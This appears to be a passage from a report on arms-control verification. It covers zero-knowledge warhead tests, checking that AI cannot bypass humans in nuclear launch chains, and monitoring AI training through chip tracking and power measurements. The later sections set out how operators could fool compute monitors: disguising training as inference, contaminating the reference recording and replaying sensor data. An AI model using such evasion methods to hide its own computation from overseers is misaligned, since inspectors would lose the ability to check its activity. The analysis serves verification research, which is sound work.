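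To calculate the score in the table, each of the seven detectors' deviations from 1,191 is squared and divided by its expected variance, and the results are added up. A genuine item should score about 7. The last column gives the probability that a genuine item would score at least as high by chance.

| Inspected pattern | Score | Probability if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
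| Swapped left to right | 453 | practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The aluminium substitution is the difficult one to detect. Two governments would have caught it if they had agreed to reject anything below 5%, but not if they had set the threshold at 1%. Longer exposures would help, since four times as many neutrons make the difference four times as large but only double the noise.

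The noise was also higher than in the ideal protocol. Random counting alone would give a typical error of about 35 bubbles, but the expected error was about 54 because the team had calibrated the detectors and measured the reference pattern only ten times each. The error from the reference measurement depends on the secret count, so it could leak information over many inspections. A host can reduce this error by taking more radiographs beforehand.

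The experiment showed that the preloads cancel the image of a matching object and leave most fakes visible. It involved no nuclear material, and the team tested only one orientation and one neutron energy. The team prepared every preload to match the reference, so the experiment did not include a host who tailors preloads and an inspector who assigns them at random.

### Resonances and an encrypting foil

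Fast neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts show an object's shape and density well, but they cause fission at similar rates in uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and uranium-238. Glaser and colleagues therefore suggested additional measurements with slower neutrons, which would make it easier to detect a fake with the right shape but the wrong isotope.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a rival method to address this problem. Each isotope absorbs neutrons especially strongly at certain energies, known as resonances, so missing neutrons at those energies indicate which isotopes the beam passed through. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) describes a simulated warhead comparison that uses resonances. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*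 (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports an experiment showing that the method is feasible.

The MIT method protects the secret with a foil instead of a preload. The foil contains some of the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts the inspector does not know, and it is in the beam when the inspector measures the reference and the declared item. If the foil and the warhead together absorb as much as 5 mm of uranium would, the warhead could account for 4 mm of that or for 2 mm. The inspector learns only that the total is the same for both objects, although the total sets an upper limit on what the warhead contains.

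The earlier MIT systems recorded the whole neutron spectrum digitally, which raised the familiar problem of trusting a computer near a warhead. The circuit that Kowitt and colleagues described in May 2026 has about 500 large analogue parts and counts neutrons only in agreed time windows. Slower neutrons take longer to cover the two metres to the detector, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. One window, from 54 to 58 microseconds after the generator's pulse, covers a resonance of uranium-235. The other, from 95 to 105 microseconds, covers energies at which neither uranium isotope has a resonance. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. Using this ratio prevents a host from imitating uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies.

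The team used a foil of highly enriched uranium, 0.7 mm thick and 91.7% uranium-235, as a stand-in for a genuine warhead. They put strips of uranium enriched to 19.8% in front of it as the encrypting foil. The fake was a 2 mm plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, with a piece of polyethylene to match the hydrogen in the other target's plastic case. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. Repeated measurements of the highly enriched uranium agreed across two days.

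On a day between those two, the generator's output varied by more than 15% with the same set-up, and Kowitt and colleagues left the data out of their main result. After they corrected the data with a digital counter, the ratios were 0.382 and 0.465, about 3.6 standard errors apart. That difference would still point to a fake, but the correction needed the kind of equipment the circuit is supposed to replace. They propose measuring both windows at once with a second analogue channel, which would cancel the effect of slow changes in the source.

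Highly enriched and depleted uranium also differ about as much as two kinds of uranium can. Uranium of intermediate enrichment should give an intermediate ratio, but inspectors would have to count for longer to be sure of it. The team had no plutonium to test, and the flat plates were much simpler than a warhead. The team also did not rotate the targets, which is how the earlier MIT method catches a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape. Researchers elsewhere are working on similar ideas. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, for example, has published a zero-knowledge scheme that uses deep learning.

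### Where the first warhead comes from

Both methods establish only that two objects are alike. All the items the host presents could match one another and still be empty containers, so inspectors need another way to confirm that the first one is a real warhead. In September 2014 specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia to look for weaknesses in the Princeton proposal. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the proposal "pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere".

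Glaser and colleagues would have the inspectors choose the reference at random from deployed weapons. A host determined to cheat would then have to disarm many of its own missiles by fitting them with dummies. Suppose it had put dummies on a tenth of its missiles, all built like the fakes it planned to hand over. If the inspectors took references from three randomly chosen missiles, the chance that all three were dummies would be about 1 in 1,000, and a single genuine warhead among them would expose the fakes.

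This works well for warheads still in service, but not for a type that the host has retired completely, because inspectors have no deployed example to choose. The limitation matters because old types are likely candidates for dismantlement. For fully retired types, inspectors might have to rely on documents and on an information barrier that at least confirms that the reference contains plutonium.

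The reference warhead must be present at every later inspection, as Marleau and colleagues point out, so inspectors also need seals and surveillance to be sure that nobody has swapped it in the meantime. Other template systems avoid this by storing a measurement of the warhead instead of the warhead itself, but then the two sides have to protect a secret file that neither may alter.

A comparison also requires a physical signature that stays the same between measurements. Two warheads built from the same drawings will differ slightly, so the parties must agree on how much difference to tolerate, and a cheating host can exploit whatever tolerance they allow. The detectors must be stable too. If bubbles changed with age, for instance, the inspector could tell the host's older bubbles from the new ones and work out the preload.

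These conditions limit how far the method can extend beyond warheads. The method tests whether two things are the same, but a state's promise that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons is a different kind of claim. No government has offered a command system that others accept as properly under human control, so inspectors would have no reference to compare other systems with.

### What a failed test gives away

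The protocol protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest and makes no mistakes. If the neutron generator failed to start, the tube in the earlier example would hold only its preload of 3,000, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000 to get the secret number. If the warhead were slightly out of place, the image would show the outline of its parts.

Smaller mistakes can leak information over repeated measurements. If the exposure is always 1% too short, a genuine warhead adds 1,980 bubbles instead of 2,000. Nobody would notice a shortage of 20 in one measurement with a typical error of 71. But averaging 100 measurements reduces the typical error to about 7, and the shortage starts to show. The shortage is larger where the warhead lets more neutrons through, so the pattern of shortages forms a faint image of the warhead. Marleau and colleagues warn that information can accumulate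 this way and suggest emptying all the detectors into a box before counting, so that the inspector cannot tell which position each count came from.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) offers another safeguard. After the measurement, the detectors are photographed on film, which is left undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they contain no secret information. The inspector compares the released detectors with the developed photographs to check that the host has not altered them.

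Letting the host withhold results protects an honest host from accidents, but a dishonest host who sees that a fake has failed could keep the detectors and blame a misaligned container. Marleau and colleagues note that this option weakens the advantage of the inspector's random choice. The parties could agree to treat repeated refusals as failures, but a host with faulty equipment would then appear to be cheating.

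Inspectors will also want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trust it. Testing a fake with a warhead's preload could expose the secret, since an empty container would add about 5,000 bubbles to the 3,000 already there. The demonstration would have to use unclassified objects with their own preloads, and the inspectors would have to accept that the equipment works equally well on a warhead.

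Philippe and colleagues see the risk of leaks as a possible deterrent, because a host that cheats may reveal its design. That makes sense between two nuclear-weapon states, but if the inspector is from a non-nuclear-weapon state, the same leak could help spread nuclear weapons and raise the problem of Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The method is attractive for inspections by non-nuclear states because a test that goes well avoids this problem, but the host has to be confident in advance that nothing will go wrong.

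### Whom the proof convinces

Zero-knowledge proofs usually convince only the person who takes part. Suppose American inspectors tested warheads in Russia and gave Norway a complete record. The record would contain random-looking numbers close to 5,000, which anyone could have made up. The test convinces the Americans because they know Russia could not predict their choices, but Norway cannot know whether the two governments agreed on those choices beforehand.

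Cryptographers often want this property because it stops Bob from passing Alice's proof on to others. In arms control it is a drawback because, as Marleau and colleagues observe, the host and the inspector may both want to show third parties that they have not colluded. Non-nuclear states would be important third parties, since they were promised disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

One remedy would be to let other states take part in the random choice. If Norway, Brazil and Japan each contributed a secret number to the draw that assigns the preloads, none of them would have to trust the others, because the result is unpredictable as long as one state chooses its number honestly. Their representatives would still have to be in the room to check that the host followed the draw. They would also need evidence of where the reference warhead came from, which would require access to the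 missile bases.

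## What an inspector of nuclear command software would need to see

No nuclear-armed state has opened its command system to foreign inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's weapons. How far this is true depends on what a state has promised. Suppose a state pledges that no AI output can trigger or transmit a launch order without a human decision. This pledge is narrower than what the UN General Assembly demanded in 2025, and it gives an inspector something definite to look for.

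The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a human decision. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, imagines a president approving one attack option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike their targets. A human decision would precede every strike, so the state could claim to have kept its commitment. A 2024 US law refers to "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", and Vaddi thinks this implies that people further down the chain must act too. We assume here that the parties choose the strict reading, in which an authorised person decides on each order and other people must act before any weapon is launched.

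### Turning the pledge into a map

An inspector can draw a command system as a map of components joined by links. Some components contain AI, some are launchers, and others are gates, where nothing passes until a person acts. The state keeps its pledge if every route from an AI component to a launcher goes through a gate. The inspector can test this by deleting the gates from the map and looking for any remaining route from an AI component to a launcher.

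The United States is estimated to have 250 systems, so a complete map would have to cover 250 × 249 = 62,250 possible one-way links. Inspectors can avoid checking most of these by working backwards from the launchers. If five systems, including the gates, surround the launchers, inspectors have to check only the links into those five, of which there are at most 5 × 249 = 1,245. They would not need to know which of the other 245 systems contain AI, because anything those systems produced would still have to pass a gate.

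Random sampling helps much less here than in a plutonium store, where a thief has to empty many small cans. A state that wants to bypass its officers needs only one hidden link, so inspectors would have to examine 1,183 of the 1,245 possible links for a 95% chance of finding it.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

The host could offer evidence ranging from a signed statement to a look at the launch switches.

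| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would disclose | Why it might not last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written declaration | What the government says its policy is | Almost nothing | A new leader can change the policy |
| Architecture diagram | How the host says the parts connect | Links whose loss would cut off the forces | Engineers add and reroute connections |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | That a program matches an earlier copy | Possibly which version is running | Every update changes it |
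| Witnessed demonstration | That the system waited for a person in the cases shown | Procedures and reaction times | It covers only that day's software and settings |
| Operating logs | That people approved the recorded actions | Exercises, alerts and working patterns | The host controls what it records next |
| One-way links and two-person mechanisms | That no signal could pass where inspectors looked | Site layout and what an intruder must overcome | The host can add a cable or a radio |

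Declarations are easy to make, and governments have already made several. Russia, for example, told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A declaration gives inspectors a claim to test, but the policy behind it can change quickly. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its adoption of AI and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also required that the systems remain controllable.

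An architecture diagram would serve the same purpose as the design questionnaire in IAEA safeguards. But a host is unlikely to provide one, since the British hosts of the 2010 exercise withheld drawings even of a mock weapons site.

The fingerprint is a hash, like the one used to check an information barrier's program, but experts from both sides would have read that program first. If nobody outside the host's government has read the command software, a matching hash shows only that an unknown program has not changed. The host's computer also calculates the hash, so a rigged machine could run one program and give inspectors the hash of a clean copy of another. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code that is actually running, and that a determined adversary could disguise its purpose fairly easily.

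Even a hash can leak information. Anyone with copies of a commercial operating system can hash each version, compare the results with the host's hash, and learn which version the host uses and therefore which known flaws it may still have. The host can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation, but it must still update its software. If each of 250 systems received one update a month, inspectors would have 3,000 new hashes a year to ask about, and the host would not delay an urgent security patch until they were satisfied.

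In a demonstration, the host would feed in a simulated attack and let the AI report it while everyone kept their hands off the controls. If no order went out, the system would have passed. Suppose, though, that a hidden function bypasses the officers for a fraction q of all possible inputs. The chance that n random tests miss it is

(1 − q)^n

A thousand tests would almost certainly expose a function that responds to one input in 100, but would have about a 90% chance of missing one that responds to one in 10,000. If only a secret 64-bit code triggers the function, no practical number of tests will find it. Testing live equipment is also risky. In November 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake into an operational American command computer caused a false alarm.

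Logs would cover drills, tests and false alarms, but not a decision to use nuclear weapons, because no state has used one in war since 1945. The host can make tampering detectable by including in each entry the hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. This protects the entries the host recorded but does not show that it recorded every event.

Physical features are easier to judge. A one-way link can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A launch centre could use one to send an AI planning program the number of missiles ready, and the program could send nothing back. A two-person mechanism might have two keys that must be turned together but are too far apart for one person to reach both. An inspector can examine either without reading any code.

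### Why methods made for uranium fit badly

Inspectors can detect plutonium by its radiation, but software emits nothing equivalent. Nuclear accountancy also relies on removed material being missing from where it was, whereas copying a program leaves the original in place.

The IAEA's timeliness goals range from one month to a year, but an operator can change a software setting in seconds. Inspectors could respond only by leaving monitoring equipment permanently inside the command system, where the host would have good reason to regard it as a spying device.

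The same code can also be permitted in one place and forbidden in another. A state might use a program to estimate how likely it is that radar tracks are incoming warheads. The state keeps its pledge if the program's output goes to an officer's screen, but breaks it if the output goes directly to the transmitter for launch orders. The code and the model's weights are identical in both cases, so a device that compared them behind an information barrier would show a pass both times.

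Lin points out that people generally cannot interpret the vast set of numbers in which an advanced model stores what it has learned. An inspector verifying this pledge would not need to, because they would be checking where the output goes. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", which is convincing for promises about what the software can do but less so for a promise about how the equipment is connected.

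### AI beside missiles and fissile material

Arms control has dealt before with technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies and uses two variables to explain the record of agreements on them. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring states need. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much inspectors could learn about things the agreement does not cover.

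| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | High | Low | Agreements with various kinds of verification |
| Production of fissile material | Low | Low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Conventional aircraft | High | High | Agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Cyber weapons | Low | High | Discussed, but no agreement |
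| AI (forecast) | Low | High | Severe obstacles to any agreement |

Enrichment plants for power stations and for bombs look much alike, but they are isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention any military risk beyond the nuclear programme. Most AI is not isolated in this way. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse access to its inner workings, because even limited information could reveal something about other weapons or products. They use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are built into many other systems.

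During the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Their assurance resembled a human-control pledge, since the shuttle could do what was forbidden and the Soviets had to rely on American restraint. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to help could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

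The theory has to be extended somewhat to cover nuclear command. Vaynman and Volpe leave out technologies that only support weapons, such as communications. They also distinguish military from civilian uses, whereas the pledge distinguishes two military uses of the same program. The evidence for the dead zone is also thin. It consists of five cases, including motor vehicles, which states do not appear to have tried to limit.

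The study's two variables also don't account for the secrecy of the inspected object itself. Both suggest that warheads, which the study does not treat as a separate case, should be easy to inspect, because they have no civilian counterpart and few uses. Warheads are hard to inspect because they are themselves secret, and integration measures only what inspectors might learn about other things. Nuclear command software combines these problems, because it is secret and much of it also serves conventional forces.

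For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after a violation had done its damage. That may be tolerable for some cyber operations, but the first clear evidence of an automated launch order might be missiles in flight.

Vaynman and Volpe's history of rockets is more encouraging. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could easily tell them apart, and the two countries agreed on limits without on-site inspections. Other scholars give more credit to better satellites.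 Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the change to the rockets and their launch sites. If they are right, states can deploy a technology in ways that make it easier to verify.

### The case for physical separation

Nuclear-armed states could do something similar in their command systems. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), head of the American non-profit Arms Control Association, proposes that AI used for early warning and launch support stay physically disconnected from launch authority. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an inspection method that would suit such a rule. The parties designate the subsystems that AI must not control as "verification zones". Inspectors examine only these zones, which makes inspections simpler and less intrusive.

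Hosts may also find the rule easy to accept. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand over consequential decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A leader who wants to keep that power already has a reason to install gates. This makes open automation less likely, but it doesn't help an inspector check whether a particular gate works.

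In a hypothetical inspection, a state has 40 underground centres that launch missiles from silos, and inspectors choose one to visit at short notice. The host covers the equipment but leaves the cable entries visible. The inspectors trace each cable and find that incoming orders reach only a printer. They use an electrical meter and a disconnected test circuit to confirm that current can flow to the launcher only while two people turn their keys. They seal the cabinets before leaving.

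Much of this evidence would be hard to fake on short notice. If the host had automated all 40 centres, the visit would probably expose it. If it had automated only one, one visit would have a 2.5% chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to visit 38 centres for a 95% chance. A small radio receiver behind a panel could also defeat the cable check, unless the host let the inspectors open the panel.

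A more basic problem is that the crew's job is to obey. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, tells ChinaTalk that the United States is highly confident its people would carry out a president's launch order, because they train for it. Crews check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise. If software could compose an order with valid codes, two people would turn their keys even though the gate the inspectors had checked was working as designed.

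Inspectors would therefore need to find a second safeguard at the point where an order gets its codes. If part of each code existed only on a printed card that a person had to read out, software without access to the card could not complete an order alone. But to confirm that no electronic copy existed, inspectors would have to learn how the state makes, stores and distributes its launch codes, which are among the most dangerous secrets to share.

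Backup launch routes are even harder to inspect. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. McGuire describes Russia as the only country with such an automated system and attributes it to Moscow's distrust of its own personnel. Accounts differ on how much Perimeter leaves to people. Inspectors who saw only the normal route would learn nothing about Perimeter, and a state has a strong reason to hide the route it would rely on after a first strike. Missile submarines are similarly hard to inspect because inspectors can visit them in port but not on patrol.

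The inspectors' nationality also matters. An American who saw the wiring of a Russian launch centre could help to plan an attack on it. A Brazilian would have less use for the information, and Article I of the NPT would restrict a Brazilian's access to command systems less than it restricts access to warheads. Other non-nuclear states might also trust the Brazilian's report more. But Brazil has never run a nuclear command system, so its inspectors would find it harder to notice what the host had left out of the diagram. The host would also worry about who else might obtain the inspectors' notes.

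Physical evidence may become weaker as command systems are modernised. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at a February 2025 workshop noted that much of the American system is too old to support AI in operations straight away. Old equipment with its own wiring is fairly easy to inspect. But the United States is replacing analogue equipment with digital, a change that Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026) associates with new vulnerabilities. Kimball reports that the Pentagon also plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command. On a shared digital network, two systems may be separated only by a software setting, so inspectors would again have to check code. The workshop's participants saw an opportunity to decide where AI belongs while modernisation was still at an early stage. That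 stage is also an opportunity to prepare for inspection, because engineers can add separate wiring and mechanical switches to a design much more easily than to a finished system.

### A person who only approves

Even if the gates worked perfectly, an inspector could confirm only that a person acted. Lin imagines a command chain with no humans below the national leader, who receives a confident recommendation from the software. The leader's approval would satisfy a pledge like the one the United States and China made in 2024, even if everything the leader knew about the attack came from the software.

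A little arithmetic separates this formal control from effective control. Let f be the chance that the software raises a false alarm in a given year, and a the chance that the leader approves retaliation when it does. The yearly chance of a mistaken order is then

f × a

The fraction of false alarms acted on, a, is 1 without a human. A leader who goes along with 95% of false alarms lowers it to 0.95, removing only 5% of the risk, while a leader who rejects 95% of them removes 95% of the risk. The switches and cables look the same in each case, so inspecting them cannot show how much risk the human removes.

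In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American missile attack and correctly reported it as a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. Lin's analysis of the 1979 training tape suggests that such a judgement requires looking beyond the sensor data. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data of a real attack, so an AI that combined those data would almost certainly have reported one.

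Inspectors could try to measure a, how often a leader would approve a launch on a false alarm, directly by watching drills. To be 95% confident that the leader approves fewer than one in 20, they would need to see 59 refusals in a row from a leader who didn't know these were drills. No president would agree to that. An adversary would also learn from the results how easily it could deceive or provoke the person in charge.

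Logs might help an inspector tell whether officers lower in the chain of command exercise judgement. Accepting every AI assessment within five seconds would hardly count as judgement, although quick agreement could also mean that the assessments were obviously correct. The workshop report by the Federation of American Scientists refers to considerable research showing that people follow machines' instructions even when they can see reasons not to. It also warns that people may lose skills as they rely on machines.

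AI can also shape a decision by what it leaves out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses generated by algorithms. If software reduces 40 possible responses to three, the leader still chooses, but no human considers the other 37. An inspector who examined only the leader's final choice would see nothing unusual.

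Extending the inspection to everything that informs the leader would make it almost unlimited. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many networks outside NC3 feed into them. He wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. Such a rule could help a president judge the advice, but foreign governments could not tell whether officials were following it.

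A ban on AI at these earlier stages would be easier to define, but nuclear-armed states are unlikely to accept one. Kimball reports that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission. McGuire calls keeping AI out of NC3 altogether "profoundly wrong" because he expects it to improve early warning greatly. He would exclude AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit would also be the easiest to inspect, but it would not cover the influence at earlier stages that worries Shanahan most.

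Another proposal is to set a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends this, arguing that errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not humans stay in the loop. The ceiling would cover both human and machine errors. But showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million a year would take about three million years without an accident. In practice, the host would calculate the risk from the failure rates of the system's components, and inspectors would have to rely on the host for those rates.

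Inspectors could more easily verify a more modest promise, such as a state's commitment to give its leader at least one warning channel that doesn't use AI. This could be a radar display with its own cable to the command centre. Inspectors could trace the cable and compare the display with a known test signal. The host would have to reveal where the cable ran, and perhaps how well the radar worked. In a crisis, the leader could check the AI against this channel if someone looked at the display in the few minutes available.

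## Checking limits on AI training without seeing the model

Training a large AI model is harder to hide than a single link that could let a nuclear-armed state bypass its launch officers, because the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity use without seeing the model. Researchers have therefore proposed a chain of checks that starts at the chip factory and ends in a secure facility that repeats parts of the computation. So far, these checks exist only as designs, simulations and laboratory tests.

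### What a large run needs

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the chips run examples through the model, calculate how every weight should change, and update the weights. Using a finished model, called inference, only requires running inputs through it. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, so many proposals set their limit in operations. In 2023 the United States began to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the rule was temporary.

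Suppose that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With its share of the servers, network and cooling, each chip might draw 1.4 kW, which makes about 40 MW in all. The operator can shrink the site by taking longer or by dividing the work, although dividing it makes communication between the chips harder.

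| Arrangement of the run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| One site, one year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| Six sites, 100 days | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| Six sites, one year | 1,300 | 2 MW |

The chips in a training run usually work in step. They calculate at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that this cycle makes the power use of a whole data centre rise and fall in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of requests changes constantly.

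### The proposed chain

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic scheme in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards. The chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors could read the fingerprints on a sample of chips, then repeat parts of the recorded training to see whether the resulting weights matched. Later proposals add checks that do not depend on the chip itself.

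| Step | What stays secret | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Everything the chips compute | Inspectors could count chips now; remote checks need more secure chips | Chips sold before registration began |
| Data-centre declarations | Workloads, but not the site's location or size | Ready once states agree | A state can leave out a site |
| Satellites and power meters | Code and data, though a fast probe may reveal something of the model | Satellites in use; meters tested on single chips and in simulation | Small sites and disguised work |
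| Interconnect limits | Code, weights and data | Minor changes to existing equipment | Training methods that communicate little |
| Hashed workload logs | The contents of the log | Designed, not built | Work that never enters the log |
| Re-running samples | Code, weights and data, if the facility is secure | No trusted facility exists | Records made to fool the test |

### Counting chips and computing time

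Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find and several small ones can work together as one large one. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to agree to halt or limit AI development.

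Inspectors could begin by visiting to count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras that would show whether anyone removed a chip. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, states could do this almost immediately with current technology.

A chip could also show roughly where it is by signing replies to messages from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. The inspector learns the chip's region but not its address. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret signing key could have another computer reply from the declared region while the chip was used elsewhere.

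Chips already in use are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but only 15% to the facilities that house them. The 100-day run in the example would need about one chip in 700. Epoch looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably locate more.

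Inspectors could keep accounts of computing time at each declared site, much as the IAEA does for plutonium. At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. To show that none of them went into a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations, the operator would have to account for at least 92% of the chips' time. A state with a million chips would have to account for more than 99%, because it could combine small amounts of unaccounted time from many sites. The IAEA has the same problem at large reprocessing plants, where a small unaccounted share of the plutonium could be enough for a weapon.

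### What electricity reveals

Satellites can help find undeclared sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. A single site running the 100-day example would draw four times that much power, but each of the six smaller sites would fall below the limit.

A meter on the supply cable at a declared site could detect the rhythm of training. In October 2026 Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated data centres. Their program follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two readings a second. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

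The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a training run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, causing the detection program to miss up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

In April, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The October figures provide some, but only for simulated data. Other machines whose power use follows a similar cycle could also set off the alarm.

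A probe on the cable of an individual chip gives far more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one to record an Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is easiest to recognize when the chip updates the weights, because the chip then spends more time moving data than calculating and draws less power.

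Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the operator trained only a small set of added weights and hid the brief updates between long stretches of inference. Detection then fell to between 48% and 88%, but an extra test for the dip in power raised it to at least 98%.

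The chip's built-in sensors can give similar results without a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy using these sensors, but only 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. A dishonest operator could also replay old readings from permitted work, because the operator's own software reads the sensors.

These classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, recording permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

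The monitor depends on a reference recording that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 reference samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and showed no sign of a fault. An operator could therefore hide that form of training by secretly training for 90 seconds while the inspectors made the recording. Zero-knowledge warhead tests also depend on a genuine reference.

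The host also has reason to worry about such probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical emissions to recover a model's design and even its weights. A slow meter at the edge of the site should reveal much less, so a host should find it easier to accept.

### How much work a meter can miss

Recognising training is a different task from measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues tried to measure the amount of computing from energy use alone. This is difficult because some operations use more energy than others. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes about half the energy of multiplying some other numbers. An operator can therefore run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

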